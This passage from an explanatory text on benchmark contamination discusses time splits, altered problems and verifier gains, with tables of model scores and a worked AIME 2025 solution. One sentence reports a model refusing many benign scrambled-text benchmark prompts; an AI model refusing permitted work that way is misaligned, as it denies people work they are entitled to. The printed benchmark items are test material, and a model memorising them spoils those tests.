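Lightman and colleagues used string matching and n-grams to search the generator's mathematical training text for MATH problems, but warned that such a search can miss rewordings posted online. They also saw no clear signs of memorisation in the solutions they read. The verifier often found correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few per cent of the time, and they took this low rate as a sign that the generator had not seen those problems.

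But a model can also produce a partly memorized answer only 3% of the time. The team generated 1,860 solutions per problem, so the verifier would have had about 56 correct ones to choose from. The team's better evidence is that the verifier also beat majority voting on exam questions published after the team had compiled the pretraining data.

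## Test problems written after the training cutoff

A search of the training data can miss a leaked problem, but a problem written after the developers collected the data cannot be in it. Researchers therefore compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff, a method known as a time split. If a verifier raises the score on the newer problems, the generator did not get those answers by reproducing a leaked copy.

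### Dating the problem, the generator and the verifier

A careful time split starts with the date each problem first appeared anywhere. A contest problem may have circulated earlier on a forum, and a journal article may have come out earlier as a preprint. The researcher then finds the latest date of any training data that could have reached the system, including data used for the generator's pretraining, fine-tuning and RLVR, and data used to build the verifier. Only problems that first appeared after that date count as new. Finally, the researcher measures the verifier's gain (the score with the verifier minus the score without it) separately on old and new problems.

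A leak of test problems into the training data can make a gain larger or smaller, as these made-up cases show, so a leak doesn't always produce a gain that shrinks on problems written after the cutoff.

| Answer | One try | Best of 100 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised well | 90% | 100% | 10 |
| Half remembered | 3% | 95% | 92 |
| Never seen, but within reach | 20% | 100% | 80 |
| Never seen, and very hard | 0.01% | 1% | 1 |

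If the generator has memorised most of the old problems well and the new ones are not too hard for it, the gain is larger on problems written after the cutoff, even though the old ones leaked into the training data. The gain on the new problems is therefore the more useful number, because recall of leaked answers cannot have produced it. The dispute over Qwen2.5 already included a rough time split, with AIME 2024 as the older set and AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench as the newer ones.

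### Recent exams as an early test of a verifier

Lightman and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They took 234 questions from the latest AMC contests and AP exams, which test American school pupils on university-level material. A generator built on GPT-4 wrote 100 solutions to each question. The researchers compared a majority vote with two verifiers, one trained only on whether final answers were right and one trained to judge each step.

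| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Final-answer verifier | Step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The step verifier scored 11.6 points above the vote, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. The final-answer verifier scored below the vote on all three AP exams, so its small overall lead came entirely from the AMC questions.

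Because the exams were newer than the pretraining data, leaked answers are unlikely to explain the step verifier's lead. This assumes the exams were also absent from the 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text used in a later training stage. The result shows only that the verifier was good at selecting from the generator's 100 solutions, which already included every correct answer it picked.

### BioStudyBench and its dating rules

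*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, October 2026) applies much stricter rules. It tested whether AI agents could match the findings of new biomedical studies by analysing public data. All the studies first appeared between July and September 2026. Developers of the eight models reported training cutoffs from September 2025 (Qwen3.8 27B) to June 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5).

The team dated each study by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print. This rule excluded 95 candidates with earlier preprints. The team used new studies instead of telling models to ignore recent knowledge because earlier research had found that such instructions do not stop models from using that knowledge.

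The selection began with 404,019 records from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. Language models reduced these to 2,131 studies that analysed existing public data and made one claim that a program could score. Further screening, which disfavoured findings that GPT-6 Sol could predict from the question alone, left 25 tasks. An agent passes a task if its main estimate falls within the study's 95% confidence interval. If the finding was reported only as an association, the agent's result must match its direction and statistical significance.

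Each model attempted every task three times with data and tools and three times without either. The models passed 24% to 51% of tasks without them and 56% to 95% with them, an average improvement of 47 points. This experiment tested data and tools rather than a verifier, but a claim about a verifier needs the same kind of comparison, with and without the verifier.

The results without data also show why a problem's recent date is not enough to prove that a verifier gave a model new knowledge. Given only the questions for all 2,131 studies, GPT-6 Sol reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. It still matched the direction and significance of 83% of the findings that reported an effect. It matched only 16% of null findings because it usually predicted an effect. The model may have inferred the results from older research, since the answer to a new question can depend on an old fact, or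 from the tendency of published studies to report effects. Someone who saw only the 83% figure might have concluded that a verifier supplied the knowledge, when the generator could have produced the same answers by guessing.

Problems written after one model's training cutoff may predate the cutoff of a later model. *USA* (2026), a September study of training methods for language agents, describes AIME 2025 as a recent contest that can reduce contamination risk for models with earlier cutoffs. However, the contest took place in February 2025, before the cutoffs of all eight models in Li and colleagues' study. *USA* also uses 33 problems from the February 2026 HMMT, a university-run contest. That contest took place after the cutoffs of the four open-weight models in the BioStudyBench comparison, but before those of the four closed models.

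### Old problems in new contests

A new contest can include old problems. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, test models on mathematics contests within hours or days of the event. Using OpenAI's Deep Research to search the web, they found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT 2025 problems.

The first AIME 2025 problem, for example, asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b those numerals mean b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when the first divides the second. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the number b + 7 must divide 56. With b above 9, that leaves b = 21 and b = 49, so the answer is 70. A model that had learned the division from an older page would only have to exclude the values of b that are 9 or less and add the other two.

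Balunovic and colleagues say that the matches are mostly easier problems and do not affect their overall results. That is reasonable for strong models, which solve nearly the whole contest, but less so for weak ones. Eight problems are worth 27% of the score, and the smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 20%. The overlap could account for much of that score, though a small model may also solve easy contest problems without help. These matches resemble the semantic duplicates that text searches miss, and checking the contest date does not catch them either.

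### Later training, newer verifiers and live search

The cutoff can also be wrong, because a developer's published date may cover only pretraining and the developer can update a closed model after its release. Balunovic and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but argue that adding new material to a model's training normally takes longer than the few days between a contest and their test. That argument does not apply to a researcher who tests a model on the same contest months later.

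Some systems also use a verifier that is newer than the generator. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to judge pairs of responses. Part of the reward came from gpt-5-mini, a later model, which compared the models' critiques with critiques written by people. The study was not a contamination test, but in a similar design, problems written after the generator's cutoff could still be in the verifier's training data. The verifier could then give the generator information about answers that the verifier had seen in training.

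An agent that searches the web can find answers published after its training cutoff. In BioStudyBench, the agents' literature and dataset tools return only records dated before the cutoff, block the target paper and remove links to later papers that cite it. The tools also check each date a second time, because some databases fill in 1 January when the month is missing, and a September paper could otherwise pass as a January one. Across 17,429 tool calls, the tools returned 8,071 records, none dated after the cutoff. Li and colleagues still warn that an earlier source might reveal an answer.

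### Thirty problems and changing difficulty

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so scores on it are imprecise. At an accuracy of p = 0.5 on n = 30 problems, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is 9.1 points, so a 95% interval extends about 18 points either side of the score. The difference between two years' scores has a standard error of 12.9 points, so even a drop of 20 points could be due to chance.

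Balunovic and colleagues report intervals of about 9 points either side of a 50% score, half as wide as they would be if the sample size were the 30 problems, because they take four answers to each problem and use 120 as the sample size. But four answers to one problem are not equivalent to answers to four different problems. A time split compares different sets of problems, so repeated sampling cannot make up for having so few problems.

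The verifier's gain is somewhat easier to measure because the scores with and without the verifier come from the same problems. Suppose a verifier changes the result from wrong to right on 9 of 30 old problems and 3 of 30 new ones, and never does the reverse. The gain falls by 20 points, from 30 to 10, with a standard error of 10 points, so a researcher could barely distinguish even this large change from chance.

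*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) combines AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 into a set of 90 problems, which lowers the standard error at 50% accuracy to 5.3 points. But a combined score hides changes between years, so a study that pools contests should also report each year separately.

Contests vary in difficulty, so Balunovic and colleagues adjusted for this using human contestants' results. They matched the 2024 and 2025 scores that earned people the same rank, then checked whether each model's 2024 score was higher than its 2025 score would predict. On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than predicted on the 2024 contest, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less prominent and therefore less likely to be in training data.

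A gap of 10 to 20 points is within the noise for a single model. Many models scored too high in 2024, but they all answered the same problems, so a contest that happened to suit language models would have raised all their scores. The adjustment also assumes that problems become harder for models when they become harder for people. Contamination is still the better explanation, given the smaller HMMT discrepancy and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's ability to complete AIME 2024 problems from partial text.

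*Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (Mahdavi et al., 2025) found that models scored significantly lower on more recent problems from an online forum. The paper suggests that exposure during pretraining may explain the better results on older problems, but newer problems could also be harder. One way to separate the two causes is to give the same problems to a second model with a later cutoff. Problems dated between the two cutoffs could have appeared only in the second model's training data, but they are equally difficult in both tests.

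### Eight models with no drop after the cutoff

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found no drop where one might expect contamination. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on a preprint server between May 2023 and June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from the papers into multi-step reasoning questions, each with one definite answer. After automatic filtering and a human check, 1,643 questions remained.

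Developers often train on such papers, so the models had probably seen many of the older ones. The team tested two models from each of four families, one with an earlier training cutoff than the other. The table gives accuracy on the physics questions.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | 21.1% | 22.7% | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | 21.8% | 26.2% | +4.4 |
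| o3-mini | October 2023 | 31.3% | 36.2% | +4.9 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 36.8% | 40.5% | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | 21.6% | 26.7% | +5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 33.3% | 39.2% | +5.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 15.1% | 15.5% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | 14.3% | 16.8% | +2.5 |

Across both subjects, accuracy rose by an average of 2.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. The physics figures average +3.6 points, which implies only about +0.8 in mathematics. Accuracy also did not drop consistently when only the two to five months on either side of each cutoff were compared.

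The interval is probably too narrow. It treats the eight models' results in two subjects as 16 independent observations, although all the models answered the same questions. If those questions happened to be easier, every score would rise together. The study is good evidence against a large drop, but weaker evidence that accuracy really rose.

Zhang and colleagues propose that o4-mini changed the material so much that the models could no longer connect the questions with papers they had seen. If so, the training data may well contain the source, but remembering its wording would not help the models answer the questions.

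In the first test, models had to fill in five meaningful terms removed from each paper's abstract. On 400 papers, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout. Those abstracts contain about 2,000 gaps, so each fall has a standard error of roughly 2 points or more, and none is clear evidence of a real decline on its own. Three other models showed larger falls, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on abstracts from an earlier benchmark.

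The next test used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with known release dates. On the original problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored clearly lower on those released after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones. When o4-mini rewrote 400 of the problem statements without changing the required solution, there was no longer a clear drop.

The team also wrote multiple-choice questions about dated events listed on Wikipedia, then had o4-mini reword the questions but not the answer options.

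| Model | Change after cutoff, original wording | Change after cutoff, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

With reworded questions, GPT-4o-mini's drop was still about two-thirds as large. This is not surprising, since rewording a question does not give a model information about an event missing from its training data. GPT-4's small drop became a rise. Blocking recall should remove a drop but not turn it into a rise, so noise or a change in difficulty must have contributed.

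Rewriting the problems could shrink the drop in scores from older to newer problems for two reasons. If rewriting blocks recall, scores on older problems should fall while scores on newer ones stay the same. If it makes the newer problems easier to understand, their scores should rise. Researchers therefore need to examine the two scores separately.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues looked for direct links between questions and training documents. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. The model was OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training data is public. For each question, they ranked 40 papers from that data among 10,000 training documents.

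For the fill-in questions, the source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For the questions that a language model had written, it ranked first 17.5% of the time and in the top three 25% of the time. This supports the explanation, although the fill-in questions copy their source word for word, so the method may be detecting shared wording as much as recall. Rewriting weakened the connection to the source but did not remove it, because 25% is still far above the 0.03% expected for a randomly chosen document.

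### What a missing drop can rule out

Zhang and colleagues stress that a missing drop does not mean there is no contamination. They also suggest that newer papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. Three things together determine the change that a researcher observes after the cutoff:

observed change = change due to difficulty − benefit from leaks + noise

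If leaks had added 3 points to scores on the older questions and the newer questions were easier by 5 points, accuracy would rise by 2 points and the leak would not be visible. When difficulty is stable and the sample is large, if accuracy doesn't fall on the newer questions, that limits how much leaked items could have helped. Harder questions can also lower accuracy without any leak.

The limit also applies only to the sampling method the researcher used. If all the old problems were like the half-remembered answer in the first table and all the new ones were like the unseen, very hard one, single-answer accuracy would drop by only 3 points after the cutoff, while best-of-100 accuracy would drop by 94 points. A study of single answers could find no clear drop even if a verifier's gain depended almost entirely on leaks. To test a claim about a verifier, researchers need to compare scores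 on old and new problems both with and without the verifier.

How researchers plot the results matters too. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 322 programming problems in which a program must query a judge for hidden information. For each year, the paper averages the single-answer scores of six models on all problems released in that year or later. The averages changed gradually as the starting year advanced, with no sudden fall.

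Averages of this kind can hide a sudden fall. Suppose a benchmark has the same number of problems from each year between 2018 and 2025, and a model solves 60% of those from 2024 or earlier and 40% of those from 2025. Its average is 57.5% for problems from 2018 onwards, 55% from 2022 onwards, 53% from 2023 onwards, 50% from 2024 onwards and 40% for 2025 alone. The averages make a sudden fall of 20 points look like a gradual decline with a 10-point step at the end. The InteractBench result is evidence against a very large effect at one date, but separate scores for each year, compared with each model's own cutoff, would be a more sensitive test.

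### Problems that nobody had solved

Testing on unsolved problems is the strictest version of this check. If no one has solved a problem, the training data cannot contain its solution, and the researcher does not need to know when the developers collected the data. But it is hard to establish that no one has solved it, since "unsolved" often means only that the people who keep a list of open problems do not know of a solution.

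The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture from July 2026 is an unusually clean case. The conjecture concerns maps that send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map changes volume near each point. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first one, so no two points can end up in the same place.

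According to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), the mathematician Akhil Mathew asked Levent Alpöge on 19 July whether a counterexample could exist. Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who also works at Anthropic, gave the task to the company's model Claude Fable. It returned a map from (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R). With the shorthand u = 1 + xy and w = u²z + y²(1 + 3u), the map is

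P = uw

Q = y + 3xw

R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z)

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), which readers can confirm by substitution. 李 reports in *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！* that researchers checked the determinant and the collision with symbolic, numerical and exact rational calculations soon after Alpöge announced the result. The conjecture was famous and had been open for 87 years, so a published counterexample would very likely have been noticed. The model therefore almost certainly did not recall the answer, though it may have recalled useful techniques.

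In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions, and Weil deleted the announcement. Finding a solution in the literature is not evidence that a model can derive one, but it is still useful. Eight months earlier, Joseph Myers had written in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a record of discussions among users of a proof checker, that an AI without original ideas could help researchers by pointing them to an old, obscure paper.

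A literature search may not show whether a model recalled a result, because some results are known but unpublished. To rule out recall of an unpublished result, outsiders would need records of the training data and of what people told the model.

Even a result that is certainly new does not show that a verifier supplied it. Checking the Jacobian counterexample takes only algebra and arithmetic, and the rules of those do not contain the counterexample. A simple pass-or-fail check could not have conveyed much of it either, since choosing one candidate from a million conveys at most 20 bits. Three polynomials of degree up to seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 possible maps, and specifying one of them would take about 570 bits.

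Many maps could be counterexamples, so the number of possible maps alone does not show how hard the search was. But a million blind guesses would be likely to succeed only if about one map in a million were a counterexample, and then mathematicians would probably have found one long ago. Most of the information must therefore have come from the generator or from feedback on intermediate steps, which can convey more than a final verdict. To measure what checking contributed, researchers could rerun the search without checking, with the same number of attempts. They would have to use the original model, because a later model's training data may include the published counterexample.

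## Altered versions of known problems

New problems can be harder or easier than old ones, as well as less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Researchers therefore also alter old problems and compare a model's scores on the two versions. Each altered problem has a matching original, unlike the arithmetic problems in RandomCalculation, which are unrelated to the MATH-500 problems they replaced.

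### Six changes to one problem

In one problem from MATH, ten people sit at a round table, and a host picks three of them at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. The host can pick three people in 120 ways, and 10 of those are sets of three consecutive people, so the answer is 1/12.

| Change | New version | Answer | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
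| Rewording | How likely is it that three random guests at a circular table for ten form an unbroken row? | 1/12 | Numbers, method, answer |
| Renaming | Ten knights sit at a round table, and a king picks three | 1/12 | Numbers, method, answer, most wording |
| New numbers | Twelve people sit at the table | 3/55 | Wording, method |
| Different method | The three speak in a random order. What is the probability that the second speaker sits next to both others? | 1/36 | Numbers, most wording |
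| Reversal | The probability is 1/12. How many people sit at the table? | 10 | The relation between the quantities |
| Contradiction | Add that the table has only eight seats, one per person | None | Everything else |

A template produces new numbers automatically. With n people at the table, the answer is

n / C(n, 3) = 6 / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

A template also needs limits on its inputs. For n = 3 this formula gives a probability of 3, so n must be at least 4.

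*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changes problems so that they need a different method. If the middle of three neighbours must speak second, only two of their six possible speaking orders qualify, so the answer falls from 1/12 to 1/36. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses problems, both to test models and to make training problems for reinforcement learning. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which entrants predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will still solve altered versions of it, including versions with contradictions.

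Rewording a known problem stops a model from retrieving a stored answer if it needs the exact text to find it, but not if it can match the problem by meaning. Changing the numbers makes the stored answer wrong but leaves the stored method usable. Changing the problem so that it requires a different method makes both useless, but usually also makes the problem harder.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out that a model that relies on memory may keep giving the old answer after a problem's meaning has changed. An answer of 1/12 for twelve people is therefore better evidence of recall than another wrong answer would be.

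### Comparing gains instead of scores

As with a time split, the useful comparison for a claim about a verifier is between two gains:

difference of gains = (guided − unguided score on originals) − (guided − unguided score on altered versions)

Here is a made-up case.

| | Without the verifier | With the verifier | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| Altered versions | 30% | 48% | 18 |

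The verifier's gain is 12 points smaller on the altered problems than on the originals. The guided scores alone differ by 22 points, but 10 of those points are lost even without the verifier. If the altered versions have new numbers and new answers, the 18-point gain that remains on them cannot come from repeating stored answers, though the other 12 points might.

They might also come from a difference in difficulty between the original and altered problems. Suppose nothing has leaked, and a perfect verifier picks the best of four answers. If the generator solves 40% of the originals and 10% of the altered versions on one try, and every problem within a set is equally hard, the gains are 47 and 24 points, a difference of 23. With starting scores of 80% and 60%, the gains are 20 and 37 points, a difference of −17. Researchers can check for this by altering comparable problems that the model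 has never seen and measuring the same difference there.

### VAR-MATH and the five-in-a-row rule

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) turned problems from AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 into templates and generated up to five versions of each. They tested base models and models trained with reinforcement learning. Their loose score is average accuracy over the versions. Their strict score, which they recommend, gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every version.

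Strict scoring, which counts a problem as solved only if the model solves all five versions, exaggerates the effect of an alteration. A model that solves each version 80% of the time, independently, solves all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Its score would fall from 80% to 33% even if the new numbers made no difference.

The abstract of *VAR-MATH* reports that RL-trained models declined by an average of 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. These are relative declines from the ordinary score to the strict one, and the six models averaged include Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no RL training. With loose scoring, the same six models declined by about 15%, 16% and 14%. One of them, Light-R1-7B-DS, scored 40.8% on the original AIME 2024, and on the altered versions it scored 23.8% with strict scoring and 40.6% with loose scoring, so almost all of its apparent decline came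 from the scoring rule. A fair strict comparison would require five correct answers in a row on the original problems too.

The loose scores make it possible to calculate an actual difference between gains. The trained models DAPO and SRPO start from Qwen2.5-32B, and Oat-Zero starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Trained model | Contest | Gain on originals | Gain on altered versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
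| DAPO | AMC 2023 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 0.6 |
| DAPO | AIME 2024 | 42.9 | 43.0 | −0.1 |
| DAPO | AIME 2025 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 4.4 |
| SRPO | AMC 2023 | 53.3 | 46.5 | 6.8 |
| SRPO | AIME 2024 | 46.8 | 39.0 | 7.8 |
| SRPO | AIME 2025 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 0.6 |
| Oat-Zero | AMC 2023 | 28.7 | 31.7 | −3.0 |
| Oat-Zero | AIME 2024 | 23.2 | 14.4 | 8.8 |
| Oat-Zero | AIME 2025 | 4.4 | 5.2 | −0.8 |

Most of the gains remained when the numbers in the problems were changed, which would be unlikely if reinforcement learning had mainly helped the models recall stored answers more reliably. The largest difference, 8.8 points, is for Oat-Zero on AIME 2024. This is consistent with the other signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen this contest, but it amounts to fewer than three problems out of 30.

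The AMC result for the same model is more surprising, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many AMC problems from partial text. Changing the numbers in the problems lowered the base model's score from 36.9% to 22.7%, so recall may well have helped it before training. But the gain from training was no smaller on the altered versions, so a leak can inflate a baseline score without inflating the gain.

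Strict scores would have given a misleading difference in either direction. On AMC, DAPO's strict gain is 66.7 points, more than its gain on the originals. On AIME 2024, its strict gain is 27.5 points, and the difference rises from −0.1 to 15.4.

The loose scores also have a weakness, because a model can pass some of the questions by remembering the original answer. This would make a real effect of recall look smaller. One AMC problem asks for the angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3. Its template varies the slopes but keeps the angle at 45 degrees, so a model that remembers "45" passes every version. Another template includes the original number among its five values. Only 24 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems were suitable for templates, and the total of 126 questions is consistent with five versions of each plus the other six problems unchanged.

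### Simple and hard changes in MATH-Perturb

Huang and colleagues asked 12 doctoral students to alter 279 of the hardest MATH problems by hand. The students wrote a simple version of each problem, which the original method still solves, and a hard version, which it does not. They kept the edits small and made sure that both versions' answers differed from the original answer.

The simple changes had little effect on strong models' scores. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% after simple changes and 78.5% after hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%, respectively.

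Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set, which developers freely train on, and 115 came from its test set. The table gives accuracy for each group in per cent.

| Model | Originals, training set | Originals, test set | Simple changes, training set | Simple changes, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 | 24.4 | 35.4 | 26.1 |
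| NuminaMath-7B | 51.2 | 33.0 | 44.5 | 33.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 97.4 |

MetaMath did six times as well on training problems as on test problems, but this advantage disappeared on altered versions of the problems. This is about the clearest evidence of recall possible without access to the training data. On the altered versions, Llama and NuminaMath kept roughly half of their advantage. The training problems may be easier for small models, or these models may have learned methods from them that still worked after the problems were altered. The size of the remaining advantage is uncertain because there were so few problems.

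Hard changes lowered every model's score by roughly 5 to 32 points, but the new problems were harder by design, so the drop alone is weak evidence of memorisation. The errors are more informative. On the round-table problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the speaking order as irrelevant and answered 1/12. It was wrong in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of those errors were of this kind. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors per model and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to a memorised method or assumption.

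After hard changes, less than 10% of wrong answers exactly matched the original answer for 15 of the 18 models, and 14% to 16% did for the other three. The models seem to fail less by reciting stored answers than by using a familiar method where it no longer applies.

### AIME with fresh numbers

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates template writing. GPT-5 turns a problem into a template and writes code that picks suitable inputs and code that works out the answer. The answer code must reproduce the known answer when given the original inputs. The study first appeared in February 2026, and the figures here come from the November revision. Sixteen models answered each question five times.

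| Benchmark | Originals | New versions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

Scores fell clearly only on the 2024 and 2025 contests, which are both hard and widely copied, and they fell twice as far on the 2024 contest. GSM8K is widely copied but easy, and Beyond-AIME is hard but less widely used. The amount of editing doesn't explain the larger drop for 2024, since a score that combines changes in numbers and text averaged 0.28 for 2024 and 0.30 for 2025. The order of the drops was the same when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the templates.

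The new versions of the two contests were about equally hard for the models. Most of the contrast comes from the originals, where the 2024 score was 5 points higher, as expected if the models remembered more of that contest.

Cheng and colleagues call this the signature of familiarity. The evidence is good but not conclusive. As they note, the size of an edit does not measure how much harder it makes a problem. Their confidence intervals cover variation between the 16 models but not variation from the choice of problems, and each contest has only 30 problems. If new numbers typically raised or lowered a problem's score by 30 points, the difference between the two years' drops would have a standard error of about 8 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 7.1 points.

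The loose scores in *VAR-MATH* show the opposite pattern. Its four strongest models lost an average of 4.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.5 on AIME 2025. One of them, o4-mini, has a published training cutoff of June 2024 and lost 6.4 points on AIME 2025, which was held eight months later. Recall can't explain that loss unless the model had seen older near-copies of the problems. The loss is nearly as large as the 7.1 points that Cheng and colleagues found for the same contest. The 14-point drop on AIME 2024 remains the stronger evidence that models were familiar with the problems.

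Neither result isolates the effect of a verifier. Cheng and colleagues tested finished models and did not compare them before and after verifier guidance. They propose a more precise test of familiarity, which is to alter problems from both an old contest and one held after every model's training cutoff. If familiarity is the cause, altering the problems should lower scores only on the old contest.

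### Newer models and odder changes

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) keeps the numbers and answers of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems but scrambles the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order. The prompt explains how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely maintained their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, and these refusals were scored as wrong answers. The accuracy of open models fell by up to 54% on average.

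These results are weak evidence for or against recall. A model may fail because it has trouble unscrambling the text, and one that succeeds has first written out the original problem, so a memorised solution would help it as much as it would on the unaltered version.

Štefánik and colleagues give examples from olympiad problems in which rewording one problem lowered GPT-5.2's score from 100% to 60%, and adding typos to another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These are selected cases, so they show that large drops occur but not how often. Every score they list is a multiple of ten. If that means the models tried each version ten times, the drop from 60% to 30% could be due to chance.

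In their competition entry, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) examined which changes make models fail. An added contradiction was the decisive change in 43% of cases, while surface changes such as renaming or typos were decisive in 10% or less, though only seven problems qualified for this analysis. In all 20 cases where the organisers had labelled two of the four open models on the same problem, the models were either both robust or both fragile. Recall would be more likely to vary between models with different training data, although much of that data comes from the same web. The agreement therefore suggests that fragility depends mostly on the problem and the change made to it.

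In a separate test on 164 AMC problems with contradictions, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B detected the contradiction in none of 274 answers and gave the original answer in 44% of them. Giving the original answer is consistent with recall, but also with overlooking the added sentence and working out the rest of the problem. Ishraq and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-4B detected contradictions somewhat less often in problems whose text was more familiar to it. This link weakened and was no longer clear when they compared problems of similar length.

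### Drops that have nothing to do with memory

New numbers can make the same method harder to carry out. With 48 people at the round table, the answer is 3/1081, and a model that knows the formula has more chances to make a mistake. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for the versions of GSM8K-based templates that were hardest for each model. For Qwen2.5-72B, random versions lowered accuracy by 2.2%, and the versions found by the search lowered it by 9.0%. Both sets used the same templates, so the size of the drop depends partly on how researchers choose the numbers.

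One of the failures that *VeRA* presents as a sign of familiarity may instead reflect added difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro solved a question about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed when the shape had 12 sides. The new version has 4,096 colourings instead of 256 and requires cases with up to six corners of one colour instead of four, so a careful solver with no memory of the original could also fail. The other example is more convincing. DeepSeek V3.2 solved a puzzle on a 5 × 5 grid, then treated a 1 × 2 grid as if it were 2 × 2. The new puzzle is smaller, so added difficulty is a poor explanation for the failure.

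Flawed items lower scores as well, since every model fails a question with a wrong answer key. Experts checked 209 new versions in the AIME and Beyond-AIME sets and accepted all of them. When GPT-5 also changed the computation to make problems harder, only 75.4% of 2,299 items passed the first check. Some programs mishandled boundary cases, and some questions could be read in two ways.

Human-made templates can fail too. Štefánik and colleagues give one for a triangle problem whose answer is m + n, where m/n is a length in lowest terms. Its program allows only denominators below 1,000. For BC = 100, CA = 110 and AB = 41, which meet the stated conditions, the true denominator is 18,471, so the program would mark the correct answer wrong unless a later check removed that version.

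Errors in the original questions have the opposite effect. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 2.12% of the original GSM8K questions but only 0.76% of the rewritten ones, probably because rewriting removed some faulty questions. Removing them can hide a small loss of recall.

Unstable reasoning is a third source of drops in score. A model that solves a problem six times in ten may pass the original and fail the altered version by chance. Sampling both versions repeatedly averages out these chance differences, unless someone chose the originals because the model had solved them. In that case, the next score will tend to be lower even if the problems are unchanged.

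### Leaks that survive the change

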